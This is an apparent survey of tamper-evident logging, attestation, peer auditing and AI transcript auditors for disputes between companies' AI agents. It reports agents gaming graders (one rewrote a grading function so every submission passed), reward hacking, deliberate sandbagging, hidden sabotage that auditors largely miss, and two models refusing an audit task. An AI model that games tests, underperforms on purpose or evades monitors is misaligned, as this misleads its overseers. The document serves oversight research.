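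A company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a companion standard, specifies the receipt as an inclusion proof plus the service's signature on the log's root. The recommended form leaves out the root. The checker must recompute it from the statement and the proof, then test the signature against the result, which prevents faulty software from accepting a genuine signature on an unrelated root. The check can be done offline, years later, without the service's help.

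Like a signature, a receipt does not show that a statement is true, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. Issuers can also register some statements and hold back others. As with certificates, the advice for this is to reject statements that come without a receipt from a trusted service.

Entries in the log may not appear in the order in which people signed them, unless the service guarantees that they do. Without that guarantee, an auditor cannot tell whether an approval came before a payment by comparing their positions in the log. Each receipt also reveals how long the log was when the receipt was issued, which slightly reduces privacy. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only notices of data breaches, where each new receipt would disclose how many breaches had already been recorded.

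SCITT does not settle the problem of split views either. Birkholz and colleagues require every service to keep a single history, but let the operator decide how. Kühlewind and Birkholz claim that nobody can show an inconsistent history to an auditor with access to the log, but in their security section they do not assume that a single service is enough. Where the stakes justify it, they want companies to register records with several services and check that the services agree. The second position is safer, given what Laurie and colleagues concede about logs without witnesses. Kühlewind and Birkholz still list the rules for registering agents' audit records as future work, since the standard covers only software supply chains for now.

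### Logs that stay private

A company whose agents produce thousands of records a day may not want to register each one with an outside service, even as a hash. In an individual draft that expires in March 2027, Mih proposes that the company keep its own log, built on a variant of the Merkle tree, and send witnesses only a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each checkpoint contains the log's size and summary hash, along with those from the previous checkpoint. The witness compares the earlier values with the last checkpoint it accepted. If they differ, it must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. An ordinary SCITT service could also register the checkpoints, but unless it makes this comparison, its receipt proves only that a checkpoint existed at a certain time.

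The company also has to declare the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable. The interval limits how long the company has to invent or backdate an entry. With hourly checkpoints and a witness that takes a minute to respond, the agency would have up to 61 minutes after the booking to write a false G1. If a user complained within ten minutes, the agency would still have plenty of time to forge the entry. A booking agency might therefore need checkpoints every few minutes.

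Once a witness has signed, the agency cannot leave out an entry when it hands over part of the log, because the tree fixes each entry's position. If an auditor asks for entries 40 to 50, for example, the agency cannot skip 43. But the agency could run a second, secret log or never enter G1, and Mih states that the design cannot rule out either. The design also does not protect against false content, such as the falsified entries in the transcripts of the hacking incident that METR investigated.

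### What attestation adds

Witnesses protect a record only once they have signed a checkpoint that covers it. *Remote attestation* is meant to make it harder to invent a record before then. Birkholz and colleagues use a definition from the US standards agency NIST, in which hardware stores and signs measurements of a system, and another party checks the signature. The measurements are hashes of the code and settings the machine has loaded. The program usually runs in an *enclave*, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot normally look into or alter.

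In Ghanem and Al-Bander's description, an auditor would compare the measurements with those published for the approved version of the agent, then confirm that the key used to sign the audit records belongs to the attested program. If it does, no other program could have made those signatures. The auditor would then check the inclusion and consistency proofs as before.

Kühlewind and Birkholz use "attestation" for anything from a company's signed assertion about its own agent to evidence rooted in hardware. An assertion signed with the company's own key adds little to an ordinary signed log, so an auditor needs to ask which kind of attestation the company is providing.

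Even the strongest kind of attestation shows only which code ran and with what settings, not whether the code behaved well. An agent running the approved software can still drop a price limit because its language model misread a request. Ghanem and Al-Bander also mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. Attestation would have confirmed that the right package was running, but it would have caught the fault only if the evidence included the rules the package had actually loaded.

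Tampering can also happen before a message is recorded. If the agency runs its record-keeping software in an enclave, the software will accurately record each message it receives, but the agency still controls the network around the enclave and could remove the price limit before the message arrives. If the user's agent signs its requests, the agency can no longer alter one without detection, though it can still discard the request.

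Similarly, when an agent calls a language model over the internet, attesting the agent's own program does not establish which model answered, unless the model's provider attests its machines too. In principle, a provider could instead prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, but Ghanem and Al-Bander judge this not ready for the largest models. Hardware attestation also depends on the chip maker's keys, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

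### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade these protections from 0 to 3, based on who could still tamper with a record undetected. They use "provider" for the company that supplies the agent and controls its logs, and "operator" or "host" for whoever runs the agent.

| Grade | What the auditor receives | Who could still alter or invent a record undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, its operator or host, and the provider |
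| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator or host, and the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a log whose roots outside witnesses have countersigned | The provider, but only by inventing a record before committing it to the log |
| 3 | Records produced by attested code, or with a proof of what the model computed | Someone who breaks into the enclave or compromises the hardware maker's keys |

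Records at each grade reveal all the tampering and gaps that the grade below reveals, and more. The evidence for a verdict gets the grade of the weakest record the verdict depends on. If the airline's L1 has grade 3 but the agency's G1 comes from an ordinary log, a verdict that relies on both has grade 1.

In the paper's example, an agent checks a company's invoices and flags the suspicious ones, and an employee later deletes some of the flags from the agent's log. No auditor can detect this with grade 1 evidence, but with grade 2 evidence the deletion breaks a proof, which even a simple program can detect. Moving from grade 1 to grade 2 is probably the most valuable step for disputes between companies, since most of the temptation to edit a log comes after something has gone wrong. Grade 3 matters when a company might plan its deception in advance.

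Nian and colleagues use a more lenient scale, which ranks the integrity of records in four steps: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They put the interception tool they report on at the top because it both chains and signs its records. The same records would get only grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale unless outside witnesses also countersigned the log, because whoever holds the signing key could rebuild the log. One therefore learns little from a claim that an agent's logs are "cryptographically signed" without also knowing who holds the key and whether anyone outside has a copy of the root.

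The grades also don't account for whether a record helps or harms the party that could have altered it. G1 might be at grade 1, but it damages the agency, and only the agency could have altered it, so an auditor can reasonably give it more weight than the grade suggests. A version of G1 without the limit would help the agency, so in that case the low grade should count in full.

### An intact record of only part of what happened

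A record with the highest grade can still mislead, because the grade reflects who could have changed the record, not how much it describes. Ghanem and Al-Bander take their example from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which sells verification services and applied their scale to its own system in October 2026. Certisyn's software visits public web addresses and stores a hash of what it finds at each. Its register held 3,413 addresses, which the software had visited a total of 4,734 times.

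Hillier had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. At 74 of them, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read at once. At the other eight, it had cut off a compressed file at the same limit, and the part it had read was larger than the limit once unpacked. The hashes were correct, but they would have covered only the beginning of each page even if Certisyn had signed them, had them witnessed and produced them in an enclave.

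In the same register, the hashes of 298 pages changed between visits, but 294 of those pages were exactly the same length as before. Software that compared only lengths would have detected four of the changes.

Agents' records can easily have the same fault. A tool may return only the first page of its results, or a logging program may cut off long messages. If the agency's software stored just the first 500 characters of each request and the user's agent mentioned the €200 limit at the end, G1 would be intact but would not contain the limit. An auditor might then blame the user's agent.

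Hillier's remedy, which Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt, is for every record that a verdict depends on to carry a *declared scope*. This consists of three statements:

- whether the observation that produced the record ran to completion
- which set of things the record was drawn from
- what was left out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

If a record has no declared scope, an auditor may use it only for conclusions about the part observed, whatever the record's grade. The final report should also state what share of the important records had a declared scope. In the flight case, the agency might declare that its export contains every message with the given trace identifier, that the export finished, and that it omits payment details for security reasons. If the export contained no request from the user's agent, the auditor could treat the absence as a finding. Without the declaration, the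 request might have been outside the export's scope.

Ghanem and Al-Bander keep completeness separate from the four grades because someone can tamper with a complete record, and hardware can attest a partial one. Adding completeness as a fifth grade would break the rule that each grade includes the protections of the one below.

The rule works best against honest mistakes such as Certisyn's read limit. A company that wants to hide a record can still sign a false statement that nothing is missing. But it has then made a specific false claim instead of leaving a gap unmentioned, and another company's records may contradict that claim. For example, if the user's agent holds a receipt from the agency for a request that the "complete" export lacks, the receipt is evidence that the agency's statement is false.

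### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for the interception tool, Aegis, over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, which is the best available figure for speed. For each call, Aegis extracted the content, sent it to a checking service and back, looked for signs of risk and applied the organisation's rules. The slowest 5% of calls took at least 14.7 milliseconds and the slowest 1% at least 23.1. At the median delay, 100 calls in one task would add less than a second in total, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond once.

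The figure covers more than the time needed for tamper-evident recording. Aegis hashes and signs its records in the same process, but most of the steps that Nian and colleagues list are for deciding whether to allow the call, so recording alone would presumably be faster. The measured process does not include outside witnesses, receipts or attested hardware, so the figure applies to a good grade 1 log but not to grades 2 or 3. The checks can also flag harmless calls by mistake, as Aegis did with 1.2% of 500 calls, or about six, in a separate test.

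Witnesses should add little delay under Mih's design, because the agent does not have to wait for them and one checkpoint covers any number of records. Registering every record separately would add more overhead. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the auditor's verification work grows in proportion to the number of records the verdict depends on.

Storage and privacy may be the larger burden. Once records can't be altered undetected, a company also has to keep them, and many contain personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest applying the strongest protection only to the records a verdict would depend on, which again requires guessing what people will dispute.

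## How machines can check each other's logs without a central authority

Signatures, receipts and log witnesses can show that a log is intact, but somebody still has to read it and judge whether its owner behaved correctly. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) showed how machines that do not trust one another can share this job. Its system is the closest worked-out precedent for mutual auditing between AI agents.

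In PeerReview, each machine, or *node*, keeps its own log, and a few other nodes act as its *peer witnesses*. A peer witness, unlike a log witness, fetches the node's log and checks what the node did. In a system with many owners, each organisation could act as a peer witness for the organisations it deals with directly.

### The protocol, step by step

The paper's toy example is a server with 10 units of some resource, such as storage. Suppose one client requests 8 units and another requests 5. An honest server grants one request and holds the other until enough units are free. A faulty server might grant both, and each client would see only a normal reply. PeerReview catches the server as follows:

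1. **Commitment.** The server keeps its log as a hash chain. With every message it sends, it includes a signed statement of the latest entry's number and hash, called an *authenticator*. This commits it to that entry and to everything before it.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The recipient logs the message and returns an authenticator of its own, so neither side can later deny the exchange. Nor can a node invent an incoming message, because the log entry must contain the sender's authenticator.
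3. **Comparison.** The clients forward the server's authenticators to its peer witnesses. A witness takes the earliest and the latest and demands all the log entries in between. The server might have kept a separate log for each client, but no single chain can match both sets of authenticators.
4. **Replay.** The witness runs a trusted copy of the server's software, the *reference implementation*, from a saved state. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones. The reference software would never grant 13 units out of 10, so the outputs differ, which proves a fault.
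5. **Challenge.** If a node does not acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the witnesses pass on a challenge. Other nodes mark it as *suspected* and can refuse to deal with it until it answers. An honest node with a bad connection can clear itself by replying late.
6. **Evidence.** Any node can fetch the evidence and check the signatures and the replay itself, without trusting the witness who found the fault. It then marks the faulty node as *exposed*.

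The acknowledgement step would strengthen the weakest part of the flight case. The user's agent would hold the agency's signed commitment to record G1, including the €200 limit, from the moment the request arrived, so the agency could not later produce a version without the limit. If the agency refused to acknowledge the request, it would become suspected and could lose business. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, says that a main advantage of signed evidence is that it settles cases in which two nodes accuse each other.

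### What PeerReview guarantees

The guarantees depend on two definitions. A node is *detectably faulty* if it breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, directly or through a chain of messages. It is *detectably ignorant* if it never acknowledges a message that a correct node sent it.

*Completeness* means that every correct node eventually and permanently suspects each detectably ignorant node. It also means that if a node is detectably faulty because of some message, every correct node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one faulty accomplice, where accomplices are the nodes that sent messages caused by that message.

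*Accuracy* means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects one forever.

PeerReview's completeness guarantee sets no deadline for exposing faults, and the exposed node may not be the one that started the problem. Its accuracy guarantee is more robust. If all of a node's witnesses are corrupt, PeerReview may miss that node's faults, but the witnesses still cannot make honest nodes accept a false accusation.

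Haeberlen and colleagues make six assumptions:

- Each node's software is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs.
- Messages between correct nodes arrive eventually if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can break the hash function.
- Each node has a signing key tied to a single identity, and nobody can forge its signature.
- Witnesses have a reference implementation that they can start from a saved state.
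- For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

PeerReview checks only whether a node followed its protocol. It cannot detect a weather station that reports a gale when it is measuring a light breeze. It also will not catch users who offer no storage to a shared system if the protocol allows this.

### Measured costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file server, a peer-to-peer email system and a system in which viewers pass streamed video on to each other.

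The file server test used an empty request, which makes any overhead most visible. The round trip rose from about 0.08 to 1.62 milliseconds, almost entirely because of the signatures. The added delay is about a fifth of what Nian and colleagues measured for an AI agent's tool call.

Replay took more computation. With two witnesses per server, each server had to replay the work of two others, and its throughput fell to about a third. Servers could run at almost full speed during short bursts of requests by postponing the audits.

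In the email system, assigning five witnesses to each node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Its logs grew by 14.4 MB an hour, or a little under 125 GB a year. The video system's logs grew by 147 MB an hour, but 135 MB of that was the video itself, which nodes could delete after a few minutes.

The researchers also planted faults. Three email nodes claimed that a stored item did not exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. In the video system, one of 100 clients tried to watch without forwarding video to others. When it refused outright, the other nodes stopped sending it video. If it instead forwarded video only after a challenge, it sent more traffic than an honest client.

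### How many witnesses are enough

PeerReview can miss a node's faults if all of that node's witnesses are faulty too. Suppose that a share φ of N nodes is faulty and that each node has ψ witnesses, drawn at random. The chance that all of a given node's witnesses are faulty is φ^ψ, so the expected number of nodes with no honest witness is N × φ^ψ. With 1,000 nodes, 10% of them faulty, this gives:

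| Witnesses per node | Expected nodes with no honest witness | Chance that there is at least one such node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 63% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

The risk is slightly lower than the table suggests, because an honest node does no harm even if all its witnesses are corrupt. Only about a tenth of the nodes without an honest witness would be faulty themselves, so with three witnesses per node, about 0.1 faulty nodes would go unchecked on average.

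Haeberlen and colleagues turn the calculation round. If P is the acceptable chance that any node at all lacks an honest witness, each node needs

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

witnesses, rounded up. For a chance of one in a million, 1,000 nodes need nine witnesses each and 10,000 nodes need ten. Certainty is much more expensive. It would take 100 witnesses per node in a system of 1,000, and the traffic for comparing authenticators grows with the square of the number of witnesses. The researchers estimated that the email system could support about 130 nodes on home broadband with the full guarantee, but more than 10,000 if they accepted small risks of missing a fault.

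A federation of companies would probably be small enough to guarantee that every dishonest member has at least one honest witness. In a group of 20 with at most two dishonest members, two witnesses per member would be enough, because a dishonest member would have at most one accomplice.

These checks depend on nodes being unable to choose their own witnesses and on witnesses failing independently, which AI auditors built on the same model may not do.

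### Why a witness would do the work

A witness can save a lot of effort by reporting that all is well without checking the log. Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) object in *FullReview* that PeerReview does not withstand such selfish nodes, which want the benefits of a system without doing their share. Decouchant (2016) writes in a thesis on peer-to-peer systems that nothing forces nodes to carry out the audits.

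The objection is serious because a lazy witness detects no more than a corrupt one. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 nodes are faulty, as before, and that half of the honest ones skip their audits. Then 55% of witnesses are useless. With three witnesses per node, about 166 nodes have nobody checking them, compared with one if every honest node did its audits. With six witnesses per node, about 28 nodes are still unchecked.

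FullReview deals with selfish nodes by building in incentives that make following the protocol a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no node can do better by deviating alone. Diarra and colleagues proved this property and tested the protocol on video distribution and on onion routing, a method of anonymous communication. It detected faults despite selfish nodes and added little overhead compared with PeerReview. But in a Nash equilibrium, several nodes might still gain by deviating together. Decouchant's protocol, AcTinG, aims to deter such groups, partly by having nodes check whether others did their checking.

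Auditors seem to need auditing themselves. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) models a network whose members store data for customers and audit each other's storage. If everyone must take the audit reports on trust, the model has only one equilibrium in which members do not randomise: nobody stores anything, nobody audits, and everyone reports that all audits passed. Occasional independent checks of the audits, with well-chosen rewards and penalties, reverse this result.

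*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) uses fines and "forced errors" to restore honest checking in a blockchain protocol. Forced errors are deliberate mistakes that a diligent checker should catch. If an audit costs a company €1 and one log in 50 contains a planted error, a fine of more than €50 for missing it makes skipping audits more expensive, on average, than doing them. Companies that audit each other's agents could write a similar rule into their contracts.

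### What fails when the node is a language model

AI agents can sign messages, exchange authenticators and answer challenges as well as any other software. Checking their logs by replay is difficult, because it requires deterministic behaviour and a reference implementation that defines what is correct.

Many ordinary programs behave randomly, but PeerReview can usually handle this by logging the random seed and the time of each event. Language models have a further source of variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model produced 80 different outputs when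 given the same input 1,000 times, even though its software was set to always choose the most likely next word.

Engineers can remove this variation if they control the whole system. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built to give bit-for-bit identical outputs, so that the parties to a dispute can rerun the model and check whether the outputs match. But in *Audita*, a system for assigning responsibility among AI agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) could replay their models exactly only by running one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models that another company hosts, they instead run each one repeatedly and compare the results statistically.

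The lack of a specification is harder to fix. A perfect replay of the agency's agent would receive the €200 limit and drop it again, and the agent would pass PeerReview's check. Replay compares the agent only with what its own model does, so it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats.

### Rules that ordinary code can check

Haeberlen and colleagues suggest replacing replay with direct checks of the log wherever a formal specification exists, as it does for internet routing. Nobody has a full specification for an AI agent, but parts of its behaviour can be formally specified.

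Many useful rules concern the structure of the record. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under set policies, requires the log to contain a permission decision for every attempted tool call. Every call that goes ahead must also have a start event and an event for its completion or failure. A call that the policy denied must end as cancelled, not as an ordinary success. A short program can test such rules and will give every auditor the same answer, but the log must contain the fields it needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which missing approvals and timestamps limited what such automatic checks could establish.

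Rules can also cover how an agent handles its inputs. Du and Chen judge each agent by *duties* that a program can evaluate from the messages the agent signed and the messages it received. In one of their tests, an agent that combines other agents' answers has a duty to combine them by the stated method. In the flight case, a duty might be to pass on every limit that came with a request. G1 and G2 show that the agency's agent violated this duty, so nobody needs to rerun the model to check.

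Du and Chen prove that the system never finds an agent culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties, even if other agents with valid keys conspire against it. This result is much like PeerReview's accuracy property. They also prove that if agents can follow all their duties and still make honest mistakes, no such set of duties can both clear every agent that complied and catch every wrong output that caused harm. AI agents can therefore keep PeerReview's protection against false accusation, but not its guarantee of detecting every fault that affects others.

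Findings of culpability also depend heavily on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen held the facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. Companies would need to agree on both the duties and the shared witnesses before a dispute.

Checking whether an agent has passed on limits, as it must, is easy only if requests have a separate field for them. If the €200 limit appears in a paragraph of text, the checker may need a language model to recognise that the next message omits it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar check, on whether an agent has retained its constraints, and reports that nobody has measured its cost or how many real failures it catches.

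### Replaying everything except the model

An auditor can replay the software around a language model without calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that records every response from a model or tool and labels it with a hash of the request. For a model, the request includes the instructions, the user's messages, the model's name and the available tools. During replay, the system looks up the hash and returns the recorded response, so the rest of the program runs exactly as before.

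This would help locate the fault inside the agency. If the recorded model response included the €200 limit but the message to the airline did not, the agency's own code dropped it. If the response already lacked the limit, the model dropped it.

An auditor often needs only to reconstruct how a process moved from one state to the next and why somebody accepted the result. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that this should be the aim, rather than reproducing the same words. In software development, that would mean linking the accepted code to the requirements, changes, tool calls and test results.

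But this kind of replay doesn't verify the recorded responses. It would still run without errors if the agency had edited the model's response before logging it or used a cheaper model than it claimed.

### Checking which model produced an output

*Verifiable inference* means showing that a particular model produced a particular output. Its methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and in what they can miss. Karvonen and colleagues use a statistical test. Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives mathematical proofs that randomly chosen parts of the computation were done correctly, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) does so for the whole computation.

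| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost of producing the evidence | Cost of checking it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | The model and the random seed | None | One pass of the text through the model | Small deviations and short texts |
| Lim and Yong | A fingerprint of the model | 1,259 seconds for one run of a 70-billion-parameter model, with 5 of 163 parts proved | 46.3 seconds | A single false part, 98% of the time |
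| Solberg | A fingerprint of the model | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | 19 to 56 seconds | Almost nothing, if the cryptography holds |

The statistical test works because a language model's randomness comes from a seed. The model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a "temperature" T that sets how varied the output is, and picks the token with the highest total ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. A verifier with the same model and seed can recompute these totals and measure how far the claimed token's total falls below the highest. Rounding differences sometimes change which token has the highest total, but more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

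A provider that cheats produces larger gaps. Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money, within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression, of the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They set the false-positive rate at 1%. For one model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider might have been using any of several types of hardware, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

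The test is therefore better at catching a provider that cheats on every request than at settling a dispute about one message. Suppose the agency reran its model with different seeds until a request came out without the price limit, and logged only that run. The test needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed, and a booking request may be shorter than that. If the agency could also choose which seed to declare, the logged run would pass every test. Solberg's system avoids this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

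A related method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal state and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But the method shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A company could write the text itself, run it through the model and submit genuine snapshots.

Mathematical proofs do not have these gaps, and the time needed to produce them has fallen quickly. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days for a preparatory step. In November 2026, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. The real improvement is smaller than the gap between these times, because the older estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Per parameter and token,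 Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster than the system in that estimate. A 50-fold overhead is still too much for every request but looks practical for the few that end in a dispute.

Lim and Yong's method saves money by requiring proof of only a sample of the computation. The company first commits to all the intermediate results, and only then learns which parts it must prove. If it could predict the choice, it could keep altering its false results until the sample missed them. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. In the 70-billion-parameter test, the sample contained three of 161 parts, plus the first and last, which the company always has to prove. One false part in the middle would have a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of being sampled. Against a company that cheats the same way every time, 37 independent audits would give a 50% chance of detection, and 160 would give 95%.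 In a dispute about a single run, the auditor could demand proofs of more parts, up to all of them.

Exact proofs require the company to run a special version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version had the same likeliest next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions, though two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic when converted. Lim and Yong point out that a proof about the whole-number version is no evidence that the ordinary version ever produced the text. An agency offering such proofs would have to use the whole-number version for its real bookings.

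Models that their owners keep secret are the hardest for peers to check. The statistical test requires a copy of the model, and Solberg's proofs would leak a secret model after about 20,000 uses. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the model and works on one with 400.7 billion parameters. By default, though, each proof checks only one token. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts truncated answers. Without a proof of this kind, only the owner can rerun a secret model, so other companies have to trust the owner much as they would a central auditor.

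## How accurately an AI agent reads another agent's records

When replay and fixed rules cannot settle a dispute, an AI auditor can read the agent's *transcript*, a log of its messages, tool calls and results that often includes its private reasoning. Researchers measure how well auditors do this by comparing their verdicts on transcripts with verdicts the researchers already have.

### The task and how people score it

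The simplest version of the task is to answer one question about one transcript. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave language models the instructions an agent had received and a record of what it then did. They asked each model for its reasoning and a probability, from 0 to 100, that the agent had cheated.

Some auditors also report where a run went wrong. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads an agent's log after the run and identifies the stage that failed. If a tool returned a fare of $5,000 and the agent told the user $1,000, the software would trace the error to the agent's answer rather than the tool. In a dispute, the auditor should also cite the passages behind its verdict, so a person can check them without reading the whole transcript.

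Researchers usually score AI auditors against human verdicts. *MALT* (2025) describes a collection of 10,919 transcripts that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, built for this purpose. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them and found misbehaviour in 1,676. Most of it was either *reward hacking* (getting a good score in a way the task did not intend) or *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly). METR presumed that the other 8,229 transcripts contained no misbehaviour, but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Even a perfect auditor would therefore appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6% on them, so METR scored auditors only on the reviewed transcripts.

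An auditor's detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent transcripts that it flags. Most auditors give a probability that a transcript contains a violation, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold raises both rates. To compare auditors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen guilty transcript gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

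People tend to agree on the labels when the misconduct is visible. An outside annotator labelled 305 coding transcripts from *HACKTRACE* (2026) without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with 97% of them. But if people overlook a violation, the transcript counts as innocent, and an auditor that finds the violation loses marks. Researchers can avoid this by planting the misconduct themselves. METR did this for sandbagging because it found no natural cases in its existing transcripts. It told a model to underperform in various ways, then had another model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning.

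### Results on METR's transcripts

In METR's 2025 tests, the best auditors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Hall and Thompson reran the tests in October 2026 (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026) with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

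In one of the easy cases, an agent writing a program for a contest problem altered the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and said so in its reasoning. Every auditor flagged it. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that the reward hacking the auditors missed was subtler. It gives a 98% detection rate for reward hacking by GPT-5, which METR had already tested in 2025, so newer models have little room to improve on that part of the collection.

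Sandbagging is harder to detect than reward hacking because it may leave no trace in the agent's output. An agent that cheats on a coding task has to put the cheat in its code, but one that holds back produces mediocre work. METR found that access to the agent's private reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for detecting reward hacking.

The 80% figure probably overstates the auditors' ability, since METR considers many of its planted cases obvious. The UK's AI Security Institute set a harder test, in which a red team trained models to imitate weaker ones very closely. Neither automated tools nor people could identify these models by reading their transcripts.

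Auditors from another company would also have less to read. METR's auditors saw full transcripts, with reasoning where it was available. A booking agency might refuse to show its agent's reasoning to an airline, and some proposed record formats for agents replace raw text with hashes.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and both refused to assess the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that planned to use one of these models in a dispute would need to test it on similar records first.

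### Longer transcripts and better-hidden misconduct

Accuracy falls when the records look more like those of a working agent. Quan and colleagues tested six fairly cheap models on 5,021 examples from several collections, and the best had an AUROC of 0.96. Two of the collections, one of them METR's, contain runs in which an agent uses tools over many steps. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the rest, and their detection rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. The collections also differ in other ways, so length and tool use may not explain the whole drop. The study excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, whereas those from the Hugging Face hacking incident often ran to millions of tokens.

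The same score threshold can produce very different false positive rates in different models. When Quan and colleagues flagged every example scored above 50%, one model flagged 2.2% of innocent examples and another flagged 35.3%. Companies that agree to investigate any transcript scoring above 50% would therefore also have to agree on the model, or test each model and set its threshold separately.

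Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, studied carefully hidden misconduct. A human expert played a dishonest AI researcher. The expert investigated ten research questions honestly, then produced 12 more transcripts designed to reach a wrong conclusion without auditors noticing. Twenty-five human auditors had 90 minutes for each transcript, help from AI, and permission to rerun experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than chance.

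The best AI auditors scored somewhat higher than the human auditors, although the AI auditors could not run experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74, and Claude Fable 5.1, a close successor to one of the models that refused Hall and Thompson's task, scored 0.73. With only 22 transcripts, the lead over the human auditors could be due to chance.

An auditor also has to say what was wrong. The human auditors fully identified a given act of sabotage 17% of the time, and Fable 5.1 did so 32% of the time. Every human auditor missed 16 of the 33 acts. In one transcript, four of five people correctly identified one serious fault but nobody found the other two, so an auditor that has found one violation should keep looking for others.

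Auditing the same transcript more than once helps, because different auditors notice different things. When Shenoy and colleagues combined two AI audit procedures, Fable 5.1's identification score rose from 37% to 45%, with half credit given for partial answers. The combined score assumes that somebody can pick the correct diagnoses out of the reports. That may be difficult, since the human auditors often gave the right explanation a low probability and listed wrong ones beside it.

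These results also show that many of the labels would have been wrong if Shenoy and colleagues had relied on people to label the transcripts by reading them. The researchers knew the correct labels only because the saboteur had told them.

Most disputes between companies should be easier than this. In the flight case, anyone who compares what the agency's agent received with what it sent can see that the price limit disappeared. Showing that the agency dropped it on purpose would be harder. Suppose its agent dropped the limit only on bookings that paid a high commission. Each transcript would look like an honest mistake, and the pattern would appear only across many bookings. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) warns that auditors who judge one transcript at a time miss failures of this kind, and that simply letting an agent search a large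 collection of transcripts does not scale.

### When violations are rare

Even an auditor that does well on METR's transcripts would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a federation's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, of which 500 contain a violation. With an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, the results would be:

| | With a violation | Innocent | Total |
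|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

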